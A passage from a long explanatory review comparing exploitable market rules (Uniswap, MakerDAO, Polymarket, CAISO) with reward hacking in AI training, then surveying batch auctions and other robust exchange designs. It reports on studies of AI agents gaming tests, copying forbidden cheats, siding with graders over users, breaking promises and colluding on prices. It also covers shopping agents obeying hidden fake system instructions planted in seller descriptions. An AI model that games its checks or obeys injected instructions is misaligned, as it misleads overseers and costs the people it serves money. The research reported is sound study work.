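Nearly all of the 79 percent gain came from the trading rule. The jointly tuned market collected orders and cleared them together at one price, while the separately tuned market used continuous trading, which let fast agents trade ahead of slow traders. With continuous trading, the jointly tuned market's score dropped to 2.53, slightly below the separately tuned market's. The size of the gain therefore depends on the researchers' assumption that an exchange left to itself would choose continuous trading. Clearing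 orders together also turned the slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 to a profit of 9.2.

Language models took part in only six further worlds, with 180 contracts. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 read invented news items and gave a probability for each day, and a program traded on those probabilities. Clearing orders together raised the score in all six worlds, but the slow traders did slightly worse than under continuous trading. The models' forecasts were more moderate than those of the simulated agents, so clearing orders together had less of an advantage to remove.

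The payment rule also affected how much more people earned with a better agent. When the monitor earned money only for new evidence, people represented by Sonnet made 12.5 more per world than those represented by Haiku, with a margin of 2.6. When the monitor earned money for every report, the gap was indistinguishable from zero, at 2.9 with a margin of 3.9.

Repeated reports barely changed the accuracy of either model's forecasts, although one might have expected them to confuse the weaker model more. Chen and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They call the six worlds a pilot, which seems right. Claude never chose a trade or saw the payment rule, so this part of the study can't show whether it would have exploited such a rule.

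### Agents that haggled for Anthropic's employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings and money. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on the office messaging system without further human involvement. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

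Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12, so the weaker model cost its user about a fifth of a typical item's price. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

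Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this. The 17 to 11 split is consistent with a modest majority having noticed something, but the sample is too small to tell.

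The agents in this market negotiated every price themselves, so nobody exploited a badly chosen price. The relevant setting was the model each person got. If a broker or shopping service gave customers a cheap model unless they asked for a better one, many would presumably keep it, as new employees keep the retirement plan they start with. They would lose a few dollars on each trade to people with better agents, and the evidence here suggests they might never find out.

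*Project Deal* measured prices but not whether people ended up with things they wanted. One participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled follow-up, in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each employee chatted with Claude for about five minutes, and then their agent tried to trade for a book they would like. The employees also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

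Chen and colleagues also report that, in this experiment with 201 participants, the books people received scored an average of 0.55 by their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. Agents' imprecise knowledge of what people wanted accounted for 85 percent of that shortfall, leaving about 0.05 for everything else, including bad trading. A market designer could do little about the shortfall caused by imprecise knowledge by changing the rules of exchange.

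Both experiments used volunteers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, who traded with their colleagues. Anthropic notes that it did not make the first market especially competitive. An agent that only briefly trades things like used books and ping-pong balls with colleagues' agents has little to gain from studying the market's rules.

### Shopping agents that took the first offer

In the next experiment, the agents themselves had habits that others could exploit. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated markets in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a certain dish, outdoor seating and live music. A purchase counted only if it met every requirement, and the shopping agent was told to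 find the cheapest one that did.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the software gave them the three best matches. With ordinary keyword search, the leading models still did better than a shopper who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

The agents did worse when the search returned more results. Going from three results to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so the test understates what it could do. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

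The number of search results a website shows is an ordinary default setting, which its designer might choose for layout reasons. A longer list does little harm to a person who reads only the first few entries, but these agents received the whole list and made worse choices when it was longer.

The agents also favored the business that made the first proposal. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first of three proposals 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller in at least one case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60 percent of the time and the third contractor's 13 percent of the time.

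A business could exploit the buyers' habit of rewarding speed by running a faster program, without lying to anyone. Its owner would gain more from speed than from better food or lower prices, much as arbitrageurs on Ethereum gain from being first in a block. Ethereum's rules reward speed, but in this market the advantage came from how the buyers behaved, which a designer who had tested the rules only with human shoppers might not have anticipated.

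How much this harmed customers is less certain. In a related test of search rankings, all three businesses were identical. If the proposals were equally good as well, an agent that took the first one lost nothing and saved some work. The losses from longer search results are better evidence of harm, because the businesses in those markets differed. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the two problems are connected: an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive an unsuitable first proposal, which it then accepts.

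The researchers also had some businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards or invented satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The crudest descriptions contained a hidden, fake system instruction ordering shopping agents to choose that business. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all of their payments to businesses that used these hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the tactics, and GPT-4.1 did almost as well.

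Although Sonnet 4.5 resisted lies, it was also one of the two models that accepted the first proposal every time in some tests.

Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times, with invented businesses and with agents that could not learn from one purchase to the next. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Later models may compare more offers before choosing, and an owner could also tell an agent to wait for several proposals. The results are a warning about agents that keep their model's default behavior, which is how many customers will probably use them.

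### Instructions and profit

Some of this evidence suggests that language-model agents put instructions ahead of profit. The clearest case is the shopping agents that obeyed a seller's hidden command and gave up their customers' money. In the office market, one employee asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and Claude stayed in character throughout its negotiations. Another employee told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

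Instructions about bargaining had much less effect. Some employees asked their agents to negotiate hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. The aggressive agents' items sold for about $6 more, but mostly because their owners had set higher asking prices. After allowing for that, Anthropic found no significant difference in prices, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. When Anthropic reran the book exchange dozens of times, the choice of model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. Galanis's instruction to think ahead had no measurable effect either.

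A model can follow instructions about how to talk but still fail to make money from instructions about strategy. That would explain most of these results without assuming that the agents prioritized obedience over profit. The ping-pong balls also fit this explanation, because the owner had asked for a present and received one.

Some evidence points the other way. Chen and colleagues cite work by Matthew Riemer and colleagues in which reasoning models came to collude tacitly in pricing games even when their instructions forbade it. Galanis cites a 2026 study of simulated asset markets by Maitreyee Saxena and colleagues, in which advanced models adapted to less sophisticated ones and exploited them. In those games, agents could see other players' prices and profited by reacting to them round after round.

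Most of the experiments with more elaborate rules lacked that kind of repetition. The shopping agents could not learn between purchases, and Galanis's agents began each market afresh. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, a program did Claude's trading. J.P. Morgan's traders, by contrast, could submit a bid, see what CAISO paid and try something else the next day. None of these experiments combined a flaw that the agents had to discover, many chances to try things out and a reward for profit alone.

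Training can create all of those conditions. Chen and colleagues cite FLAG-Trader, a 2025 system that fine-tunes a language model directly on its trading rewards. A model trained this way in a market with a faulty payment rule could learn to collect the payment even if no one had described the rule to it.

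## What the cases share with specification gaming in AI

J.P. Morgan's staff learned to collect faulty payments by testing bids, and bot owners collect them by writing code. A model could learn to do the same through training on its own profits. The table compares the seven cases. Polymarket has two rows because it repaired its reward program and its Bitcoin contracts separately.

| Case | Setting | Agent | Who paid | Amount measured | Time until repair | Did the repair work? |
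|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap's price tolerance | Fixed default of 0.5% | Simple bots | Traders | $16.6 million in a month, at all tolerances | Unknown; changed in March 2023 | Largely, for traders who kept the default |
| Out-of-date pool prices | Pricing formula, fee and block time | Trading firms' bots | Liquidity providers | $233.8 million in 20 months | No general repair | – |
| MakerDAO's auctions | No minimum bid, 10-minute limit | Simple bots | Borrowers and MKR holders | $8.3 million | One day; a new design in 2021 | Apparently, but without an equally severe test |
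| Opening prices | 50% whatever the question | Bots, people and language-model agents | Sponsors and question writers | No total | No general repair | – |
| Polymarket's rewards | Scoring of waiting offers | Unknown | Polymarket | About $13,400 | Unknown | Partly |
| Polymarket's Bitcoin bets | Settlement on the price at one moment | Probably bots | Other bettors | $8.2 million, estimated | Six months | Yes, so far |
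| J.P. Morgan | Formula for guaranteed payments | People | Electricity buyers | $124 million returned to California | Under seven months for the first of three | New strategies followed the first two |
| Experiments | Opening prices, order of offers | Language-model agents | Mostly simulated sponsors and customers | No comparable sum | – | – |

The amounts aren't directly comparable because some are victims' losses, others are revenue before costs, and the periods they cover range from a day to several years.

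In each deployed market, a fixed rule applied to everyone at all hours, even when it worked badly. Half a percent suited a 1,000-dollar trade, and ten minutes was long enough for an auction on a quiet day. A program that checks every trade or auction will find the conditions in which the number is wrong, and it can keep profiting from them until somebody changes the rule.

How the loss grows depends on the kind of setting. A wrong opening price costs its sponsor a limited sum once per market. A badly aimed subsidy keeps losing money until the budget runs out, and draws effort toward whatever the sponsor counts. A default tolerance hurts only the people who keep it, so Uniswap could fix it on its website without changing the exchange itself. A settlement rule can give bettors a reason to distort what it measures, which also affects people who never placed a bet, such as those trading Bitcoin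 on Binance.

Repairs came fastest when the loss was sudden and the designer could see it. MakerDAO changed its auctions within a day of losing millions. Liquidity providers lose a little in each block, and many people see that loss as payment for an accurate price, so there is no similar moment when someone has to act.

### When a measure can be gamed

AI researchers have a formal definition of a measure that an agent can game. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues compare a true objective with a proxy, the measurable stand-in that the designer actually rewards. The proxy is hackable if an agent can switch from some strategy A to some strategy B and thereby score higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective:

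*J*proxy(B) > *J*proxy(A) and *J*true(B) < *J*true(A)

where *J* is the average score that a strategy earns. Suppose that a sponsor wants new evidence but pays a monitor for each report, as in the simulation by Chen and colleagues. The monitor has four ways to spend a day:

| Strategy | Reports | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Light work | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary work | 3 | 2 |
| Thorough work | 4 | 5 |
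| Copying old reports | 100 | 0 |

If the monitor must stick to one of the first three options, more reports always mean more evidence, and the proxy is unhackable. If the monitor can also copy, the proxy becomes hackable, because switching from thorough work to copying raises the number of reports from 4 to 100 but leaves the sponsor with no evidence.

Whether a rule is safe therefore depends on what the participants are able and willing to do. A person might never bother to file a hundred copies of a report for a few cents each, but a program would do so easily. The sponsor's rule could work for years and then fail because different participants arrived.

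Even without copying, the proxy fails if the monitor can mix strategies. Alternating daily between light and thorough work produces an average of 2.5 reports and 3 units of evidence. Switching to ordinary work raises the reports to 3 but cuts the evidence to 2. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can mix strategies freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every strategy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two objectives gives every strategy the same value. The average scores on both objectives change in proportion to how often the agent uses each strategy, so unless they rise in exactly the same direction, some small change in the mix raises one and lowers the other.

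Almost any practical measure is hackable by this standard, so the definition is of limited use for judging a particular market. It establishes that some change would improve the measure while causing harm, but the size of the losses depends on how hard agents look for such a change and how much they earn from it.

Researchers were collecting examples long before they had the definition. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling through the same few targets for points without finishing the race. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of such cases and invited additions. Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered others from simulated evolution, including creatures selected for speed that evolved tall bodies and fell over. These lists made the problem hard to dismiss as a curiosity, but nobody can tell from anecdotes how often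 it happens.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses the boat to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, a distinction that also matters for markets. Reward hacking describes only what a model does, whereas reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on the answer. The boat's program hacked its reward without any concept of what a reward was. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly because it expects the grader to catch cheating.

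A sandwich bot resembles the boat in this respect, since it compares numbers and does not take into account what a slippage tolerance is for. J.P. Morgan's staff, by contrast, knew the payment formula and built their bids around it. The experiments with language-model agents did not settle whether a model could also discover such a flaw through practice. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gives some reason to think so. In its four training environments with built-in loopholes, models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

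### Models that side with their grader

In training, a grader is the automated process that scores a model's work. A reward-seeking model is hard to tell from an obedient one as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To separate the two, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what models believe about their graders.

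The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. A model that serves users should write in the users' preferred style in both cases, while one that serves the grader should use the grader's. The difference between the two copies' code measures whether the model follows the users' preferences or the grader's.

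The documents had to describe a conflict, because when they gave only one party's preference, the models tended to assume that the others shared it. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party every time on short programming tasks.

They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

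| Saved version | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also followed the grader's preference over those of users and developers more often. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The researchers also tested versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

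The late version of o3 broke its promise almost as often before it had read any documents. Most of the gap between 87 and 9 percent therefore comes from the model becoming honest once it believed that honesty would be rewarded. This is arguably the more troubling result, because such good behavior would last only as long as the belief.

Nobody has shown that all training of this sort has the same effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) did not find the effect when repeating the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after such training. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release.

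By this test, any competent trader is a reward-seeker. J.P. Morgan changed its bids soon after CAISO changed the payment formula, as CAISO would have expected. The result is alarming in o3 because its developer wanted a model that keeps its promises regardless of what the grader rewards.

### How cheating spreads

Profitable tricks spread through markets by imitation, and on a blockchain traders can copy every successful trade. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with 20,111 AI agents, that tested whether agents copy each other's cheating. The agents worked on programming problems that included one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and agents could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

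Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Among agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents with an empty record had read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had not read it.

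Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop agents from cheating, because the rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always marked as rejected.

A completed trade in a market sends the same two signals, since it shows other traders a method and shows that the rules did not block it. In a filing, CAISO said J.P. Morgan's first bids were permitted but asked for a rule against them, and J.P. Morgan submitted modified bids about ten days later. The bank had its own reasons to continue, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

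In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the share was 39 percent. The habit seems to have depended on the agent still being able to see the original example.

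Warnings also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but one warning from an honest agent cut that number to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been accepted into the record.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and many of the detailed results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The study's cheating rates may also not carry over to markets, because honest code could not pass the tests, while a trader who declines to exploit a setting can usually earn something from other trades.

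### Why training favors reward-seeking

Agents in these experiments copied what they could see, but training can make a behavior more common without imitation, because it strengthens whatever came before a high score. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes this process mathematically using Trait Selection Decomposition, which aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

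The idea is close to population genetics. In the simplest equations of this type, each round multiplies the odds of a behavior by a fixed factor. Suppose a model games its test in 1 percent of attempts and the odds grow by 10 percent a round. After 50 rounds it games the test in about 54 percent of attempts, and after 100 rounds in more than 99 percent. Developers who looked early would see a rare fault and could not tell from the rate alone that it would soon appear in most attempts.

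Real training is messier, but equations of this kind have made useful predictions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that needs a single learning constant, which the developers estimated from one training run. They used that constant and measurements taken before training to predict whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A companion equation predicted gains in reward across 318 runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results.

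A trait can spread along with a high score without causing it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked features inside a model as it learned to solve school mathematics problems. A feature's correlation with reward at the start was associated with whether it grew or shrank, although the size of the change varied between features.

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as finding out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which even a very rare tendency to reason about reward comes to dominate if the training is varied enough. Working out how reward is given helps in every environment, whereas a trick that works in one is useless in most others. This is still mostly theory, and the failure to find the effect in Olmo 3 is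 a reason for caution.

Markets also select strategies, even if no program in them learns, because owners keep the bots that make money and switch off the rest. Today's bots are specialists, so a program written for MakerDAO's auctions is no use on Manifold. An agent trained for profit across hundreds of different markets would gain much more than they do from a general habit of working out what each market pays for.

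### Where the comparison breaks down

In both these markets and AI training, agents try many strategies in search of whatever the rules reward. The wording of the rules fails to match their purpose in some cases, and the designer usually learns which cases from the damage that results.

A model that games its reward goes against what its own developer wanted, while an arbitrage bot does what its owner wants but goes against what the market's designer intended. So it would be a mistake to call the bot misaligned, at least from its owner's point of view.

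A market's designer may want some of what the bots do, such as correcting prices, whereas no developer wants a model to rig its tests. The designer may therefore accept some extraction, just as a store may accept some shoplifting if it would lose more money by locking its shelves.

Tolerating a little cheating in AI training is riskier than tolerating it in market bots, because the cheating may grow or spread to other situations. A bot that profits from Uniswap's default does not become more likely to exploit MakerDAO, but Højmark and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on tests also sided more with the grader in situations outside that training.

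A developer can also fix the problem by changing the reward and retraining the model, whereas a market designer can't retrain other people's bots and has to change the rules, payments or penalties while the bots' owners study each change. But rivals in a market can limit an exploit by competing for it, as MakerDAO's keepers did on ordinary days, while a model in training has no competitor with a reason to expose its cheating.

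### Train the agents or change the rules

One response is to build agents that respect a rule's purpose. An argument for this is that written rules always leave gaps. FERC made this point when it refused to list every form of manipulation, and Hadfield and Koh make it about contracts. People get by with incomplete contracts because they share norms that fill the gaps, and Hadfield and Koh ask how developers could give AI agents a similar competence. Claude's 84 reports of a faulty test suggest that this is possible, at least in a simple case. Reporting a flaw is also more useful than just not exploiting it, because somebody can then fix the rule before a less scrupulous agent finds the flaw.

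The objections to relying on agents' good behavior are mostly practical. One bot carried out more than half of the sandwich attacks in Ethereum's public queue during the three years that Heimbach and colleagues studied. It would have carried on even if every language-model agent had refused to run such attacks. An owner who wants the profit can choose a different model or write a few lines of ordinary code. And if good behavior in training partly reflects beliefs about the grader, developers can't be sure that it will continue in a market without one.

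The alternative is to change institutions that relied on human limits. Hadfield and Koh write that the legal and commercial framework of markets was built "by and for human agents". They discuss registering each AI agent to a legally responsible person and requiring something like a professional license for agents that work in finance. Registration would not settle who is liable, because courts seldom hold people responsible for actions they could neither foresee nor control, and a person who tells an agent to "make a million dollars" can't foresee much of what it will do. Hadfield and Koh also consider treating agents as legal persons, like corporations, with assets that a court could seize.

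In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue that familiar institutions are only a small sample of the possible ones. Human institutions are built on the assumption that a skill belongs to one lasting person, who does the work, bears the duties and collects the pay, but a software agent's skill can be copied instantly. In a small simulation, 16 providers and 16 exact copies of their planning software carried out the same 64 tasks under three sets of rules. The market ended with 40 participants when each copy was treated as a new supplier, 24 when it was treated as licensed equipment, and 40 when it was treated as a successor that inherited some of the original's duties. The rules also changed who owned the copies and who owed the work.

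The simulation doesn't show which rules work better, as Gurney acknowledges, but it does reveal an assumption behind several subsidies in this reference. Manifold's bonus for each new trader and Olas's daily reward for each staked agent both count participants. Such payments make much less sense when a new participant is another copy of the same program rather than another person with different information. Manifold's users can't copy themselves at will, but an agent's owner may be able to copy the agent unless the rules make each copy costly.

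Changing the rules is clearly the better remedy for the simple bots that did most of the measured damage, because a new default or settlement rule applies to every program, whatever its owner intends. But CAISO's first two repairs each led to new bids, and a designer can close only the gaps that somebody has noticed. Well-behaved agents would help most with unnoticed gaps, because they would report the ones they found and fewer programs would be searching for gaps to exploit.

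### Should an agent decline a permitted profit?

Suppose a customer's trading agent, trained not to game rules, finds a contract worth 90 cents priced at 50. It should surely buy. The sponsor offered that price to attract better-informed traders, and an agent that refused would fail its customer and leave the price wrong.

Posting offers that can never be filled, in order to collect Polymarket's rewards, is different because Polymarket would get nothing for its money. Pushing the price of Bitcoin to win a five-minute bet is worse, since it takes money from other bettors and may well be illegal. A reasonable test is whether the person who pays receives what the payment was for. FERC drew roughly the same line when it objected that grid operators had got nothing for their extra payments to J.P. Morgan.

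The test is less helpful for out-of-date pool prices, where liquidity providers receive a corrected price but perhaps pay too much for it. An agent would have to judge whether this is a fair deal for providers it cannot consult. It could easily be wrong, and a customer who pays for a trading agent has some right to expect it to take lawful profits. A sandwich attack is easier to judge, even where no rule forbids it, because the victim gets a worse price and nothing in return.

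Developers' published guidance deals more directly with the people an agent serves. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI told the models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. That covers what an owner meant by "make money", but it does not settle how much weight the agent should give to what a market's designer meant by a payment rule, since the designer is not giving the agent instructions.

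There is hardly any evidence about what models do in that position. Højmark and colleagues tested conflicts between the grader and users, and between the grader and the developer, all of whom have some claim on the model. The closest thing in their study to an outside rule-maker was an invented European law on coding style, which they included as a control because they expected it to matter least.

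## Market rules that hold up under constant optimization

Market designers who can't count on agents to hold back can reduce the profit available to them. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several designs that assume every participant is always looking for a profit. Most of these designs change who keeps the profit from arbitrage or remove the benefit of paying for more speed, and few try to stop arbitrage itself. A blockchain exchange already clears orders together, while the support for most of the other designs comes from proofs and simulations.

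### Clearing orders together at one price

Stock exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell shares at £100.00, and then a related asset jumps in price, making each share worth £100.10. The firm tries to withdraw its offer while other traders race to accept it, and the fastest of them makes 10 pence a share. They all saw the same public price, so the profit comes only from being faster.

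In 2015 Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then clears them at a single price. Orders within an interval count as simultaneous. Firms that want the share at 100.00 must outbid each other, which pushes the price to about 100.10 and gives the 10 pence to the seller. The seller usually also has time to change the offer. A head start of a ten-thousandth of a second helps only if the news comes at the very end of the interval, which happens about one time in a thousand.

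A study by Aquilina and colleagues found that speed races accounted for about 20 percent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, the largest on the London Stock Exchange (cited in Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*). The races acted like a tax of about 0.005 percent, or 5 pounds on a 100,000-pound trade. That was a third of the effective spread, a standard measure of trading costs.

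A drawback of batching is that nobody can trade between auctions. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, say that it arguably makes price changes somewhat less continuous. According to research that Adadurov and colleagues cite, the best interval between auctions for a typical large American stock is a few seconds. They also cite later work in which Budish and colleagues explain that established exchanges have not adopted batching because they make money by selling speed.

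### Batches in automated market makers

Ethereum groups trades into blocks but carries out the trades in each block one after another, so firms pay block builders to go first. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), blockchain researchers have rediscovered batch auctions, this time as a defense against the builders.

According to the survey, one such design, the function-maximizing AMM of Andrea Canidio and Robin Fritsch, eliminates both sandwich attacks and loss-versus-rebalancing, the liquidity providers' loss from out-of-date prices. Everyone in a batch trades at the pool's price after the batch. A bot that buys and sells around a victim in the same batch therefore gets the same price for both trades and earns nothing.

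If the earlier pool of 100 ether and 200,000 dollars charges no fees and ether rises to 2,200 dollars elsewhere, an arbitrageur under the constant-product rule pays an average of about 2,098 dollars per ether and makes 476 dollars. In the batch design, competing arbitrageurs buy 4.55 ether at 2,200 dollars per ether and make nothing, leaving the pool with 95.45 ether and 210,000 dollars. Together these are worth 420,000 dollars, the same as the original deposit would be at the new price.

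Ordinary traders may pay more or less than under the constant-product rule. Somebody who buys 1 ether alone in a batch pays about 2,041 dollars, compared with 2,020 under that rule. If somebody else sells 1 ether in the same batch, both trade at 2,000 dollars. The design therefore suits busy pools, where purchases and sales often cancel out.

It also depends on competition. A lone arbitrageur would buy only 2.33 ether, to keep the price down to about 2,098 dollars, and would make 238 dollars. An honest order for all the ether worth buying at up to 2,200 dollars would earn nothing.

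Li, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *A Trilemma in AMM Mechanism Design*, prove that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. They consider three properties that a designer might want:

- traders never gain by misstating what they want;
- the pool leaves no reasonable order unfilled if it could have filled it (an order is reasonable if its price limit is no stricter than the opening price);
- everyone in a batch trades at the same price.

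A mechanism can have any two of these properties but not all three. The theorem covers pools that return to their original pricing curve after each batch. The function-maximizing AMM does not return to its curve, but its lone arbitrageur still has a reason to understate demand. *Uniform-Price Mechanism Design for Automated Market Makers* (2026) requires only that the product of the pool's two holdings never falls, which gives designers more freedom to handle unequal numbers of buyers and sellers.

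The builders who assemble the batch can also cheat, because they can see the orders, leave some out and add their own. Li and colleagues cite a measurement in which two builders produced more than 85 percent of blocks. Their truthful mechanisms assume a blockchain that ranks orders by approximate arrival time. Nobody knows whether a mechanism could be truthful and fill every reasonable order without that assumption.

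Despite these limits, batching has the best evidence of any of these designs, because CoWSwap already uses it and has negligible sandwiching. This is evidence that batching protects traders, but the case that it protects liquidity providers is mainly theoretical.

### Selling the right to trade first

A pool could instead allow arbitrage and charge for it. Milionis and colleagues suggested that competing arbitrageurs should be willing to bid what they expect to earn, and that the pool could pass the money to its liquidity providers.

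*am-AMM* (Adams, Moallemi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called the auction-managed AMM. Anyone can bid to manage the pool by offering to pay the liquidity providers a rent per block. The highest bidder sets the trading fee, up to a maximum, and keeps all the fees. Because the manager gets back the fees on its own trades, it trades for free and can profit from price gaps too small for anyone else.

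If the example pool charges a 0.3 percent fee, ether's daily volatility is 5 percent, blocks are 12 seconds apart and prices move without jumps, an ordinary pool loses about 15 dollars a day to arbitrageurs. A managed pool loses 125 dollars, as it would without fees, but by the paper's formula all except about 9 cents of that goes to the manager. If bidders compete until the manager breaks even, the rent equals the fees from ordinary traders plus 124.91 dollars. After arbitrage losses, the liquidity providers are left with the fees minus 9 cents, compared with the fees minus 15 dollars in an ordinary pool.

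The proof extends this comparison to any fee above zero. Outsiders take less from a managed pool than arbitrageurs take from an ordinary one, so people deposit more money in the managed pool until the extra return is gone. Adams and colleagues conclude that the managed pool attracts more liquidity than any fixed-fee pool whose fee is no higher than the managed pool's maximum.

The 9-cent figure would be much higher if prices jumped, because anyone can profit from the part of a price move that exceeds the fee. The rent also depends on competition among bidders. Since three firms dominate this kind of arbitrage, some pools might attract only one or two serious bids.

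Ordinary traders could lose from the change. Adams and colleagues warn that the manager, who pays no fees, could profitably push any publicly visible trade to the limit of its slippage tolerance. They also think the design might concentrate block building further.

Another problem with selling the right in advance is that some bidders know more than their rivals about how much it will be worth, for example because they already have a large order to carry out. McMenamin, Daza and Mazorra (2022), in *An Automated Market Maker Minimizing Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, point out that such a bidder can take more from the pool than it pays. Their design, Diamond, charges for arbitrage after the price has moved. An arbitrageur gets only part of the trade that an ordinary pool would allow, and the pool keeps a fixed share of the profit. If that share were 75 percent, the pool would keep 357 of the 476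 dollars in the example.

If the share is too high, arbitrageurs may stay away. Diamond would then lower it, to zero if necessary, much as the price falls in Maker's newer auctions. McMenamin and colleagues support Diamond with a proof and simulations, but it does not protect ordinary traders from sandwich attacks.

### Moving funds between pools

Some arbitrage profits come from pools that disagree with each other. Devorsetz and Herlihy (2026), in *Defensive Rebalancing in Networks of Automated Market Makers*, propose that the pools fix this themselves by transferring funds directly. Their example has three constant-product pools:

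| Pool | Before | After the transfers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 euro, 3 dollars | 2 euros, 2 dollars |
| B | 1 pound, 3 euros | 2 pounds, 2 euros |
| C | 1 dollar, 3 pounds | 2 dollars, 2 pounds |

An arbitrageur can sell 1 dollar to pool C for 1.50 pounds, sell those pounds to B for 1.80 euros, and sell those euros to A for about 1.93 dollars. If the pools move 1 euro from B to A, 1 pound from C to B and 1 dollar from A to C, trading around the three pools no longer makes a profit. The transfers also raise the product of each pool's holdings from 3 to 4, so traders get better prices.

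Devorsetz and Herlihy prove that if an arbitrage exists, some set of transfers removes it, improves at least one pool and makes none worse. They also prove that no transfer can improve one pool without harming another when there is no arbitrage. A computer can efficiently find a single best set of transfers.

A pool can even act alone. If A takes out 50 cents, trades it through C and B, and adds the resulting 1.50 euros to its holdings, their product rises from 3 to 6.25. In effect, A does the arbitrage before anyone else can. The same method works against an outside exchange such as Binance, if the pool can trade there.

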